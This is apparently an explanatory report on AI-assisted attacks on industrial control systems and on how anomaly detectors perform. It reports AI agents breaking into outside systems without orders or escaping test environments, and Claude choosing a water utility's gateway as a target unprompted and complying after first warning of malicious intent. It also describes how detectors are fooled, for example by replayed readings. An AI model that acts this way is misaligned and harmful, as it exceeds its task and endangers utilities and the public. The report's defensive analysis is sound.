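CERT Polska's main lesson from the smaller plant is that companies should report unexplained failures and disruptions as well as confirmed incidents. The Record notes that NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law, has more limited reporting requirements. Under a rule that covered only known attacks, the plant would not have had to report this one, because it did not know it had been attacked. Many of the farms may also have had no duty to report, since rules often exempt small sites.

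For most unexplained stoppages, a short note of the time, the place and the equipment that stopped would be enough. If a thousand plants each had five such stoppages a year, a national team would get about 14 reports a day, nearly all of them about worn parts and human error, and it could not spend three months on each. Nobody would need to read most of the notes unless something else happened on the same day. The smaller plant's report was useful because it existed and had a date on it, so somebody who knew about the farms could pick it out.

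CERT Polska's advice on monitoring mostly concerns the private mobile networks, which operators had treated as safe because they are separate from the internet. CERT Polska recommends treating them as untrusted, monitoring traffic between them and the plant for anything outside the connection's purpose, and centrally collecting logs from the devices that connect the two. It found that the setup that let the intruders move between sites was common in Poland, and believes it is widespread abroad. In a January 19 statement, the Polish government had already told renewable-energy sites to keep an inventory of their devices, monitor them, back up their settings and report incidents to the national response teams, according to a presentation published by ERRA (2026), an association of energy regulators.

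Netresec's *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring* argues that monitoring inside the smaller plant could have caught the intruders up to eleven days before the attack. Netresec teaches courses in this kind of monitoring, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the dates support it. The scan on Sunday, December 21 came from a PLC that had no reason to contact every address on the network. Other alarms on Netresec's list would have been less useful. One covers commands that stop a PLC outside a scheduled maintenance window, but the plant was in the middle of maintenance on December 29.

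Even with better monitoring at each site, someone would still need to watch all of them, and Poland is now setting up a team to do this. netTG.pl's *Polska energetyka wzmacnia ochronę przed cyberzagrożeniami* (2026) reports that PSE will run the team, CSIRT Energia, which is to coordinate the response when an incident involves several energy companies. PSE's chief executive, Grzegorz Onichimowski, pointed out that small, scattered sources make up more than half of Poland's generating capacity. The companies remain responsible for their own security, so the team will depend on what they choose or are required to tell it.

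## AI used against industrial controllers in 2025 and 2026

In the Polish attacks, AI probably wrote one function of one program. The following month, an intruder at the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico, used an AI model for most of the technical work. The model identified the utility's industrial systems as a target without being asked to look for such systems. Investigators can describe the model's role in detail because they recovered the intruder's files. Without such files, it is much harder to show that an intruder is using AI.

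### The gateway at Monterrey

The intrusion was part of a campaign against Mexican government organisations that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the unknown intruder used two commercial AI products. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and refined the tools for it. OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and turned it into structured notes in Spanish.

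Once inside the utility's office network, the intruder told Claude to gather intelligence about it. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the request did not specifically mention operational technology (OT), the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. Claude surveyed the network and found a server running an industrial gateway, software that passes data between a plant's control systems and its office computers. It can let staff monitor and control equipment from a web page. Claude recognised the gateway and recommended it as a priority target because it might lead to the water and drainage systems.

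Claude read the manufacturer's documentation and then ran two rounds of automated login attempts, all of which failed. The intruder went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no sign that anyone had reached a control system or gained a view of the plant's operations.

Claude was carrying out a person's instructions, not pursuing an end of its own, and the attempt on the gateway ended when that person turned to something else. But the intruder had not set out to attack the water system and, according to Dragos, showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial equipment. Claude chose the industrial target while working toward the intruder's general purpose.

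Operators may have to expect more intruders than before. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* points out that far more attackers target office networks than operational technology (OT), and that AI can steer those attackers towards OT. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, reports a similar view among security specialists, who think the expertise and effort needed to attack OT used to deter many attackers.

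### The intruder's own files

Researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, uncovered the AI's role when they found the intruder's conversations with Claude accessible online, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT*. By then the campaign was over. Live Science's *Hackers used AI* reports that it ended in mid-February and that Gambit first published on it on February 24. Gambit asked Dragos to help with the water utility. Dragos analysed more than 350 recovered items, most of them AI-written scripts, and published its findings in May.

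The conversations contain the intruder's requests as well as Claude's replies, which is presumably how Dragos established that nobody had asked for industrial systems. The largest script has 17,000 lines and 49 modules, and Claude kept revising it as parts failed. Another program went from a basic version to a professional one within two days. Dragos found nothing new in the techniques, but judged that development had taken hours instead of the days or weeks it once would have. Expert Insights reports that AI-assisted work accounted for about three-quarters of the activity that ran commands on victims' machines across the whole campaign.

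Some basic facts about the intrusion are uncertain. Expert Insights describes a solo hacker, while Live Science describes a small group. Live Science counts nine government agencies among the victims, and Dragos counts 11 organisations besides the utility. Dragos could not connect the intruder to any known group, and its main clue is the intruder's consistent use of Spanish. SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach.

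The files are strong evidence of what the intruder asked Claude for and what Claude wrote, but weaker evidence of what happened on the victims' computers. The victims' own logs would help check that.

### What the utility's network could have shown

If the intruder had kept the conversations private, investigators would have had only the utility's logs. These might show one office computer contacting many others, then a burst of failed logins at the gateway. That would be good evidence of an intruder, fair evidence of a script, and hardly any evidence of AI, because people have for decades used scripts to scan networks and try passwords. CERT Polska had the same problem with the automated requests at the smaller Polish heating plant.

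The amount of new code is a more promising clue. A programmer who finishes 100 lines of working code a day would need 170 working days, or about eight months, to write a 17,000-line script, but the whole Mexican campaign lasted two and a half months. A team of programmers could have shared the work, though, or one person could have adapted an existing toolkit.

The pace of revision may be even better evidence of AI use. If a tool fails and a new version arrives ten minutes later with 300 new lines, that is a line every two seconds, faster than anyone can type. A person could have prepared the second version in advance, so investigators would want to compare both versions to see whether the new lines addressed the error that had just occurred. Gambit and Dragos had the programs because they had the intruder's files, but a victim may have only fragments.

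The utility's logs could also have misled investigators about the purpose of the intrusion. Two rounds of attempts on an industrial gateway suggest an intruder who wanted to reach the water system. FireEye's assessment of Triton and the US agencies' assessment of Volt Typhoon both rely on inferring intent from what the intruders targeted and kept trying to reach. At Monterrey, that inference would have been wrong about the person, who had no prior interest in industrial targets. When an AI chooses some of the targets, each target is weaker evidence of what the person behind it wanted. Months of persistence, as at the Saudi refinery, would still be stronger evidence than a few failed logins.

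The AI companies held better evidence, but it was split between them. Anthropic's records would cover the intrusion and the attempt on the gateway, and OpenAI's would cover somebody turning a great deal of data into Spanish summaries. Schneier, in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, quotes a news report that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied. Such warnings leave a record, and a company can count how many an account triggers. They aren't conclusive, because security professionals ask for similar help with their clients' permission, and this intruder claimed to be one of them. According to the same news report, Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, which suggests that it was acting on an outside tip rather than an alarm of its own.

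### The Siemens advisory of August 2026

On August 19, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that attackers were using AI against a common family of Siemens PLCs. According to their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the attackers used internet scanning services to find exposed or poorly protected PLCs. They then used AI-written scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, to read and write data in the PLCs' memory. The targeted models include safety controllers, the type of device that Triton attacked.

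The agencies thought the attackers were probably studying their targets and testing their methods to prepare for later disruption. They listed potential harms, including damaged equipment and safety incidents. They described people using AI to write tools, but not an agent choosing and attacking controllers by itself.

The main text of the advisory states as fact that AI was used but does not explain how the agencies knew. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that several of the agencies referred questions to the White House and the NSA, which did not respond before publication. The agencies may have recovered scripts whose style suggested that AI wrote them, as CERT Polska did, or obtained the attackers' files, as Gambit did. They may also have had help from an AI company or intelligence sources. Of these kinds of evidence, a water utility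 could realistically obtain only the scripts.

The agencies did not name the attackers either. Two weeks earlier, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions that officials suspected were Iranian, and Greig treats the August advisory as apparent evidence that the campaign had widened. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the earlier intruders changed passwords and left some operators temporarily unable to monitor their systems. Some utilities briefly suspended water service or had sewage floods. Operators would notice losing their monitoring screens, but an intruder who only reads the PLC's memory causes no such obvious disruption.

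Legitimate monitoring software also reads data from controllers. If SCADA software reads the level in each of forty water tanks once a minute, it makes 57,600 readings a day. A disguised script that adds a few hundred more would be hard to find by looking at the requests themselves. It can be identified by the computer sending the requests, which has no legitimate reason to make them. The agencies therefore listed connections from computers other than the engineers' own workstations as the first thing to look for. They also asked operators to watch for unapproved monitoring software, connections from unexpected countries, and attempts to contact one address after another, as the intruders did at the smaller Polish heating plant.

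Changes to a PLC are easier to check than readings because there are far fewer of them. If engineers change the program or configuration of each of the forty tanks' PLCs twice a year, there are 80 changes a year, or about three a fortnight. Someone could check every one against the work orders, and the agencies recommend looking for configuration changes that have no matching work order. The comparison is strong evidence because the two records are created separately. It is only possible if the utility keeps work orders, and a town with one part-time engineer may not.

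One sign listed in the advisory is a pattern of connections that suggests an automated script rather than a human operator. This pattern could reveal automation but, as at Monterrey, not whether AI wrote the script. None of the advice depends on that distinction. Benny Czarny, chief executive of the security company OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that "the answer is not simply better AI detection" and that operators should first close the attackers' path to critical systems. He sells products for doing so, but the agencies recommend similar first steps: listing the PLCs, updating them and taking them off the internet.

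An operator can't follow this advice for a PLC it doesn't know is exposed. The agencies warn that a contractor or supplier may have set up remote access without the owner realising that the equipment is at risk. Anyone using a scanning service can then see the PLC, even though its owner believes it is isolated.

### A 16-minute test and an eight-hour one

Two companies published laboratory tests in the autumn of 2026 whose results seem to conflict. In Booz Allen's October test, AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. Townsend reports that they started from a compromise at the edge of the network and reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

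Those figures don't show whether a person approved any of the steps or whether a detector was running. If a person had to approve each step, some of the 16 minutes was spent on approval. If nothing was monitoring the network, the result shows how fast the models can move but not whether a plant could have noticed them.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an earlier test on an office network in which 18 models acted as fully autonomous attackers, each issuing commands from its own machine. Intrusion-detection sensors were running, and the company kept network traffic and computer logs. All but one of the models got into the network, and only Claude Mythos completed the whole intrusion from outside, without a stolen password to start from.

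Booz Allen scored the models from the logs rather than from the models' own claims, which means the intrusions left enough evidence for someone to reconstruct them. That is encouraging, but reconstructing an intrusion is much easier than detecting one. Booz Allen knew, as a plant's staff would not, that there was an intruder, when it had started and which machine it was using.

The response may be slow even if the alarm is prompt. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* describes another of the company's studies, in which a conventional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval. The simulated AI attacker had taken control of the whole office network in six minutes. If a team that slow had faced the October test, and the alarm had gone off at the start, approval would have come nearly half an hour after the models reached the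 control network.

Reaching a controller doesn't always lead to harm, though, and physical processes can be slow. If an intruder makes the water in the town's tank rise 20 centimetres an hour from its usual level, one metre below the rim, the tank takes five hours to overflow. An operator who sees the true level has time for a 45-minute discussion, but she would have almost no time if the device were a circuit breaker, which opens in a fraction of a second.

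The test by Forescout, a company that sells security for connected devices, went much more slowly. Its researchers already had a working attack on one model of PLC and asked Claude to adapt it to a similar model. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* that they succeeded. The work took eight hours and 32 minutes, and the AI cost $535.74, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the researchers had to steer the AI past false leads and dead ends, and that it destroyed the PLC while trying to improve an attack that already worked.

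The two results are compatible because the tasks were different. Forescout asked for an attack on the internal software of one device, while Booz Allen's models had to find their way through a network and operate what they found. Forescout also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Booz Allen was testing more advanced Claude models by August, so the eight hours are a poor guide to how long current models would need.

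The ruined PLC is still useful evidence for an overseer. Stuxnet's side effects and Triton's failed attempts led to their discovery, and an AI that breaks controllers while experimenting on them would expose itself in the same way. But staff would probably just order a replacement for a failed PLC, so someone would have to ask why it failed and keep it for examination.

### Autonomous attacks on industrial systems

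In May 2026, Dragos said it was not seeing autonomous AI attacks across industrial systems. It added that current AI models provided no new capabilities specific to these systems, but did make them more visible to intruders already in the office network.

Some later events seem to contradict this. In August, Booz Allen declared that autonomous hacking had arrived. It cited the espionage campaign that Anthropic had reported the previous autumn, the Hugging Face incident of July, and mid-August reports that suspected Chinese attackers had used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. In the October test, AI models moved physical equipment.

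None of these cases was an autonomous attack on an industrial system outside a laboratory. The incidents that Booz Allen cited involved other kinds of target. The Siemens campaign did involve controllers, but the agencies described the attackers using AI only to write scripts. Dragos's observation still fits the public record, but it is no longer safe to assume that the models are incapable of such an attack. Getting through an unfamiliar system quickly was enough to make Booz Allen's models dangerous, even without new techniques.

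"Not observed" also depends on how often investigators recognise AI's role. Suppose they recognise it in only one in ten intrusions where AI does most of the work. If five such intrusions reached industrial systems in a year, there would be a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that investigators recognised none of them. One in ten is a guess, but the Monterrey case suggests that the true figure is not high, since Gambit learned of the AI's role from files that the intruder had left exposed. The absence of known cases is therefore poor evidence that no such attacks have happened, though it is decent evidence that they are not both common and destructive, because destruction attracts investigators.

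All three companies have something to sell. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and concludes from Monterrey that plants need it. Its download page for the full report advertises its platform, which the US agencies name as one of three examples of suitable detection products, though they state that they endorse none. But a more alarming verdict on autonomous attacks would have suited Dragos better, which makes the verdict it gave more credible. Booz Allen's press release for its August report moves straight from the findings to the company's product for countering AI attackers, and in the report the company urges the United States to build up AI for both attack and defence. Forescout's admission that its test needed hours of expert help is somewhat more credible because it does little for the company's sales.

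### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In June and July 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems without any attacker telling them to, though neither incident involved an industrial controller. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). If someone else had to tell the government, the portal's own monitoring apparently raised no alarm that anyone acted on. Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the July intrusion.

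*Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (Kelley, 2026) reports a similar problem at Anthropic, where three Claude models had internet access by mistake during security evaluations and each took a different approach to hacking outside systems. An investigator who had worked out one model's method might therefore not have recognised the other two, even though all three models came from the same developer and were undergoing the same kind of test.

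Federal agencies led by CISA and the NSA responded in October with guidance on keeping models inside their test environments. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed guidance on the subject. It is voluntary and addresses the developers of the most advanced models. If an escaped agent reached an operator's equipment, the operator would still depend on its own records or a phone call from someone else to find out, as the utility in Littleton did.

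## Anomaly detectors tested at realistic false-alarm rates

Operators who depend on their own records cannot read all of them. Anomaly detectors can pick out the few readings in process data that may matter, and many have scored very well in published tests. Several 2026 studies examined how detectors perform when false alarms are limited to a rate a control room could tolerate, or why earlier scores were so high.

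### From a prediction to an alarm

A detector on process data first predicts the next reading. In the water-balance check on the town's tank, for example, it might use the flow meter readings to predict that the level will rise 20 centimetres in an hour. If the level sensor shows a rise of only 17 centimetres, the 3-centimetre difference is the residual. Residuals are rarely zero, because water ripples and meters are imprecise, so the detector also needs an estimate of their normal size.

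The simplest detector raises an alarm when a single residual passes a limit. A better way to find a small fault that persists is to add the residuals up. The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, write in this form:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + zₖ − b), with an alarm when Sₖ > τ

Here k is the number of the reading, zₖ is the size of the residual at that reading, and Sₖ is the running total, which starts at zero. The detector subtracts the bias b at every reading to allow for ordinary error. When the total reaches the threshold τ, the detector raises an alarm and resets the total to zero. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the total from going negative, so a long run of small residuals cannot offset later large ones.

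Suppose the tank's residual is normally about 1 centimetre, and the operator sets b at 2 and τ at 5. In a normal hour the sum would change by 1 − 2 = −1, so it stays at its minimum of zero. If the tank starts to leak 3 cubic metres an hour, the residual becomes 3 centimetres and the sum grows by 3 − 2 = 1 each hour, passing 5 in the sixth hour. Ripples could cause a single residual of 3 centimetres, but they are unlikely to cause six in a row.

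Murguia and Ruths use a squared residual scaled by its normal variation, which lets them combine sensors that measure different things. They choose the threshold to meet a false-alarm rate fixed in advance. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection. Factories use the same method for quality control, and ISO's *Control charts* (2021) is an international standard for it. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a manual for statistical software, describes a version that counts shifts in only one direction, so a waterworks could run one sum for leaks and another for overfilling.

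Most recent detectors replace the water-balance calculation with a model trained on recordings of normal operation, which serve as the baseline. The remaining steps are much the same.

### A simulated chemical plant and a real sodium loop

Researchers usually test detectors on simulators or a few public datasets. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) ran the same test on a simulator and a working facility. The simulator was the Tennessee Eastman process, a public model of a chemical plant, with 53 measurements and commands. The facility was a test loop that circulates liquid sodium, with 143 measurements and commands.

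Blakely, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, compared 11 detectors from four families:

- The classical family has four statistical methods. One is principal component analysis (PCA), which learns how a plant's readings normally rise and fall together and measures how far new readings depart from that. Process industries have monitored plants in this way for decades.
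- The neural family has two neural networks. One compresses the readings and tries to reconstruct them, and the other forecasts them.
- The dependency family has two methods that check whether the usual statistical relationships between measurements still hold.
- The causal family has three methods that try to learn which measurements drive which others.

Blakely altered recordings of normal operation to imitate attacks. Seven kinds of disturbance could run on both the plant and the simulator: a slowly drifting sensor, a sensor losing precision, small changes to targets like those an operator makes, an artificial oscillation in flow, a control loop pushed towards instability, coordinated changes to related measurements, and a replay of earlier readings. Two more ran only on the plant, because the simulator lacked the equipment.

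Each disturbance has four levels of severity. Level 1 stays within ordinary variation. Level 2 often goes beyond it but remains inside the allowed range, level 3 concentrates near the ends of that range, and level 4 can exceed it. The allowed range differs between measurements, so the same level means a different number of degrees or litres on each. The main results are for level 2, because level 1 is by design hard to tell from normal operation and a plant's ordinary limit alarms might help at levels 3 and 4.

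Before seeing any results, Blakely set a false-alarm limit of 0.1 per cent, or one in a thousand normal readings. The detectors worked on one reading every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, so a detector that judged every reading would raise about three false alarms a day at that rate and about 29 at 1 per cent.

A disturbance counts as caught in the table if the best detector in the family flagged at least 80 per cent of the disturbed readings at level 2. Blakely deliberately sets no pass mark, so this threshold is only for counting.

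| Family | Caught on the simulator | Caught on the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Neural | 2 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Dependency | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Causal | 6 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

The classical methods still performed fairly well on the plant, but the others mostly did not. The neural detectors flagged at most 12 per cent of the readings in each of the seven disturbances. The dependency family flagged every reading in one disturbance and at most 2 per cent in each of the others. The causal family flagged every reading in one and 65 per cent in another, but both figures changed noticeably when Blakely repeated the runs from different random starting points. Even the classical family fell from 100 per cent to 6 per cent on one disturbance. No family flagged the replayed readings on either system, which is a serious gap because Stuxnet replayed readings at Natanz.

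These rates are per reading, which makes some of them look worse than they are. An hour-long disturbance covers 120 readings. A detector that flagged only 10 per cent of them would raise 12 alarms in that hour, compared with about one every eight hours normally, and an attentive operator might well notice the increase. Blakely also distinguishes between the share of readings flagged and the share of disturbances noticed.

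A simulator might still help a plant choose a detector. Detectors that did better on one system tended to do better on the other, though at the 0.1 per cent false-alarm budget the two rankings disagreed on about 22 per cent of pairs of detectors. Blakely claims a positive association but not a statistically significant one. A detector's detection rate on one system did not reliably predict its rate on the other.

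Blakely acknowledges that the two systems differ in more than being simulated or real, so the study cannot show that simulation itself caused the gap. Blakely also cites an earlier comparison of thirty methods by Hartung and colleagues that makes the gap more believable. They found much lower scores on real plant data than those commonly published for the same simulator, though for ordinary faults rather than attacks.

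The sodium loop was also running steadily in 96.4 per cent of the labelled stretches of its record, with no startups or shutdowns. Blakely expects that neural detectors could do better in a plant that often changes state, because a fixed statistical model of normal operation would fit it badly. The test recordings came from the same period as the training data, and nobody has measured how much that helped each family of detectors. Four detectors used only 20 to 30 of the measurements, to save computing time.

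Two other limits matter more when the intruder is an AI agent. Blakely added the disturbances to existing recordings, so the plant's controllers could not respond to them. The disturbances also did not adapt to the detector, whereas an agent adjusts to the results of its actions. The published rates therefore apply to fixed disturbances and are weak evidence about an intruder that changes tactics.

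### Thirty sites and one attack a year

The figure of three false alarms a day assumes that the detector judges one reading every 30 seconds, but many systems record faster. At one reading a second, a detector makes 86,400 decisions a day, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent produces about 86 false alarms. Thirty sites, roughly the number of wind and solar farms that intruders attacked in Poland, would produce about 2,600 a day. If each took five minutes to check, checking them all would take 27 people working eight-hour shifts.

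Very few of those alarms would be real. Suppose the thirty sites together suffer one hour-long attack a year, and the detector flags every second of it. The detector would raise 3,600 real alarms and about 946,000 false ones that year, so about one alarm in 264 would be real. A more sensitive detector would not solve this problem, because it arises from the rarity of attacks.

The count makes the detector look worse than it is because it ignores when the alarms occur. An hour of continuous alarms at one site looks quite different from 86 alarms scattered through a day, so an operator could wait for several in a row before responding. This helps, but much less than it would if false alarms were independent, in which case three in a row would occur about once in 32 years at each site. In practice, a sensor that has drifted sets off one false alarm after another until somebody recalibrates it.

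Sources disagree on how many false alarms a plant would accept. Blakely calls three a day "a small enough load to argue about" and leaves the decision to each site. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) cite an industry view that even one every six months can be too many. For a detector that takes a reading every ten seconds, that rate is about one false alarm in 1.6 million readings. They could not guarantee a rate better than one in a thousand for their own detector, partly because they had only six days of normal operation to calibrate it.

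### A high score from one long attack

Most published detectors come with an F1 score instead of such a budget. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged readings that belonged to an attack with the share of attack readings that the detector flagged. It is calculated from individual readings, so a long attack affects it more than a short one.

Suppose a test has ten attacks, one lasting ten hours and nine lasting 20 minutes each, for a total of 13 hours. A detector that finds only the long attack, with no false alarms, flags 77 per cent of the attack readings and gets an F1 score of 0.87, even though it misses nine of the ten attacks.

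Koistinen and colleagues found nearly this situation in one of the field's most widely used datasets, the 2015 recording from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working water-purification plant. The recording contains 41 attacks, one of which accounts for a very large share of the attack readings. The paper gives that share as more than 40 per cent in one place and about 60 per cent in another. A standard neural detector scored 0.72 and detected five attacks. The team's own detector scored only slightly higher, at 0.77, but detected 15.

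They then changed their detector to raise an alarm at sudden jumps rather than at every abnormal reading. The false-alarm rate fell from 0.4 to 0.1 per cent and the number of attacks detected rose from 15 to 20, but the F1 score fell to 0.03. The score fell because the detector now raised an alarm near the start of an attack and then mostly stopped, which operators would prefer.

Counting detected attacks can also make a detector look better than it is, because with 41 attacks in four days, some random alarms will coincide with an attack. Koistinen and colleagues checked which components their detector identified, and in 15 of the 20 cases it was the right one or one directly affected. A version that used only summaries of network traffic raised alarms during nine attacks but consistently identified the wrong controllers, and they concluded that it had detected the attacks by chance.

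About 40 per cent of the readings counted as false alarms for the detector on process data came just before or after an attack and were related to it.

### A baseline that no longer fits the plant

Plants change as pumps wear, sensors age, and engineers alter the configuration. When Koistinen and colleagues ran their 2015 detector on attack-free recordings made at the same testbed in 2017, the false-alarm rate rose to about 1 per cent, or three to four alarms an hour. The same few sensors repeatedly caused these alarms. Resetting the threshold with 2017 data brought false alarms under control in the 2019 recordings, but the detector no longer found attacks effectively.

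A detector can therefore perform poorly because its baseline is out of date, because its model's residuals look much the same in attacks as in normal operation, or because its threshold is in the wrong place. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) offer a way to tell these causes apart and examine five detectors on SWaT and two other industrial datasets.

They set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of the normal readings in the training data. On the later SWaT recording, the fifth detector flagged 1.3 per cent of normal readings, but the other four flagged about 80 per cent, which made their alarms useless. One of those four still gave attack readings higher scores than normal ones most of the time. Shi and colleagues made a small change, basing that detector's threshold on recent readings, and its false-alarm rate dropped to 3.3 per cent while it flagged 71 per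 cent of attack readings. That rate is still 33 times Blakely's false-alarm budget.

Updating the baseline is a risky remedy because a detector that keeps relearning what is normal can learn a long attack as normal. Shi and colleagues measured the effect of updating with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would give 0.5. Across the 15 combinations of detector and dataset, the average AUC was 0.751 with no updates, 0.759 with updates everywhere, and 0.809 with updates only where a simple test showed that the detector's errors had grown far above their normal size. The test needed the whole recording, so a plant could not yet use it live, and it did not work reliably on a chemical process run in short batches.

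A model that predicts normal operation better does not necessarily detect attacks better. On one dataset, Shi and colleagues cut a model's average prediction error by 27 per cent. The new model picked out attacks less well than the old one when they recomputed the baseline to match it, and slightly better when they kept the old baseline. A plant can therefore learn little about detection from a vendor's claim about prediction accuracy.

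### Attacks in the training data

A baseline can also be wrong if the intruders arrived before the recording began, as with Volt Typhoon. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested how 11 detectors perform on SWaT when attack readings are added to the training data as if they were normal.

Adding attack readings equal to 1 per cent of the training data cut the F1 scores of four of the five detectors that had done best on clean data from between 0.85 and 0.88 to between 0.31 and 0.44. Three of the four judge a reading by its nearest neighbours in the training data, so an attack reading looks normal if that data contains similar attacks. PCA and three other fairly simple methods started lower, between 0.73 and 0.81, but lost no more than 0.07 when the contamination reached 10 per cent. PCA also took 1.5 seconds to train,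 compared with more than two minutes for the best neural network.

Ozbek and colleagues probably exaggerate the damage from contaminated training data. For most of the detectors, they split the readings between training and testing at random, so a contaminated training reading could come from the same attack as a test reading, seconds apart. Real contamination would more often come from earlier activity that resembles the later attack less closely. The results are also F1 scores on SWaT, which have the weakness that Koistinen and colleagues describe. The comparison between detectors is still useful and, like Blakely's, favours simple statistical methods. A utility that is not sure its records are clean has a good reason to choose one of these methods.

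### Detectors on ordinary company computers

Operators also run detectors on the logs of individual computers to find intruders who are still in the office network, as they were at Littleton. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five such detectors on data from a large technology company's customers. The machines were Windows computers and Linux cloud servers, not plant controllers, but a plant's engineering workstations and SCADA servers are similar computers.

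These detectors map which programs started other programs, opened files or contacted other machines, and look for unusual parts of the map. All five had performed well in their original papers. Training a detector on one computer and using it on another reduced the AUC by 27 per cent on average, and moving between Windows and Linux reduced it by 38 per cent. This suggests that a company with thousands of machines can't train a detector once and install it everywhere.

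Xiao and colleagues also tested the detectors on two real attacks. In one, an intruder had taken over more than 2,000 cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. In the other, an intruder was already stealing information before anyone installed a detector. Four of the five detectors did little better than chance on either attack, and some did worse. The fifth, Nodlink, which uses the text of the commands that programs run, reached an AUC of 0.92 on the mining attack and 0.94 on the theft. It detected the theft even though its training data included it, apparently because the malicious activity was still rare compared with everything else on the computer.

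The rarity of attacks caused the same problem here as in the example of the thirty sites. In one trial on a clean test machine, 44 of about 23,600 items on the map were malicious. One detector found 42 of them but also flagged about 2,800 harmless items, so about one alert in 68 was real. A more cautious detector flagged about four items, one of them malicious. Neither detector is much use by itself to an analyst who has only an afternoon, though the cautious one would have led her to the right computer.

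On a computer whose user did new things every day, three of the five detectors flagged more than 23 per cent of activity in a week with no attack. The false alarms had ordinary causes, such as the user downloading a lot of images during an online meeting. Xiao and colleagues reduced the analysts' work by two-thirds by grouping similar alerts, so that analysts had to check only one per group. Industrial computers should be easier to monitor because they run the same few programs for years, but the study did not include any.

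### What physical knowledge and independent sensors add

These results are arguably better than they first appear. At about three false alarms a day, Blakely's classical detectors flagged essentially every disturbed reading at level 2 in seven of the nine disturbances on the real plant. Those seven included slow sensor drift, loss of precision, small target changes made to look like an operator's, and coordinated changes that preserved the physical relationships between measurements. Several were meant to escape the notice of a person watching a screen. The methods that caught them need few resources and are well understood.

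Each method missed something that another caught. Blakely found that a detector based on how fast readings change can miss an anomaly that a detector based on their level catches perfectly, so a plant should run at least one of each. Different kinds of data also complement each other. Koistinen and colleagues detected 20 attacks using process data alone, 22 using network traffic and its contents alone, and 26 using both.

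Knowledge of the physical process offers another check, because equipment behaves in characteristic ways that a recording of readings may not capture. *Time Constant* (2024) monitors how long a valve or pump takes to switch on or off. It keeps a separate cumulative sum for each device and each direction, and sets the threshold so that no more than 2 per cent of normal operations raise a false alarm on either side. This rate is higher than Blakely's budget, but it applies to each operation rather than each second. A valve that moves 20 times a day would average less than one false alarm a day.

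Other researchers build the physics into the detector. Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026) do this for slow drifts in power systems in *Physics-Constrained Optimization Framework for Detecting Stealthy Drift Perturbations*. Blakely's April 2026 slides, *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, describe a parallel effort on the sodium facility, led by Rick Vilim. That team has modeled how one part of the plant heats and cools, and plans to watch for differences between the model and the plant. If this works, it could help with startups and shutdowns, which Blakely's October comparison did not cover.

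All of this depends on at least some of the readings being true. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* cites two lines of earlier work on this problem. One shows how to estimate the true state of a system when some of its sensors give false values. In the simplest case, a tank has three separately wired level sensors and the controller uses the two that agree. The other line of work addresses replayed readings, which defeated all of Blakely's detectors. The defender adds small variations to the commands, such as opening the valve slightly more or less than necessary, and checks that the readings respond. Replayed readings would not respond, because they were recorded before the variations were made.

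A separately wired sensor costs money to install and maintain, and it is another device that can drift. It is still probably the best purchase for plant operators who worry about false readings, because they do not need to predict how an intruder would behave.

### An anomaly is not a goal

A perfect detector would report that the water level is 3 centimetres below its prediction, but not the cause. Even telling a physical fault from a falsified measurement is hard enough to be its own research problem. *Identifiability-Aware, Cost-Aware Triage of Physical Faults and Measurement-Integrity Anomalies* addresses it for energy systems.

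None of these studies claims to determine whether something is pursuing a goal, which goes beyond detecting an anomaly, and their tests would not allow it. Blakely's disturbances imitate the effects of an attack on recorded data, so there is no attacker who could be blocked and try again. In SWaT, researchers carried out the attacks by working through a list. In both cases, the people who prepared the data already knew what each disturbance was for, and the detector only had to distinguish it from normal operation.

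## Monitoring inside plant networks: a US rule and its limits

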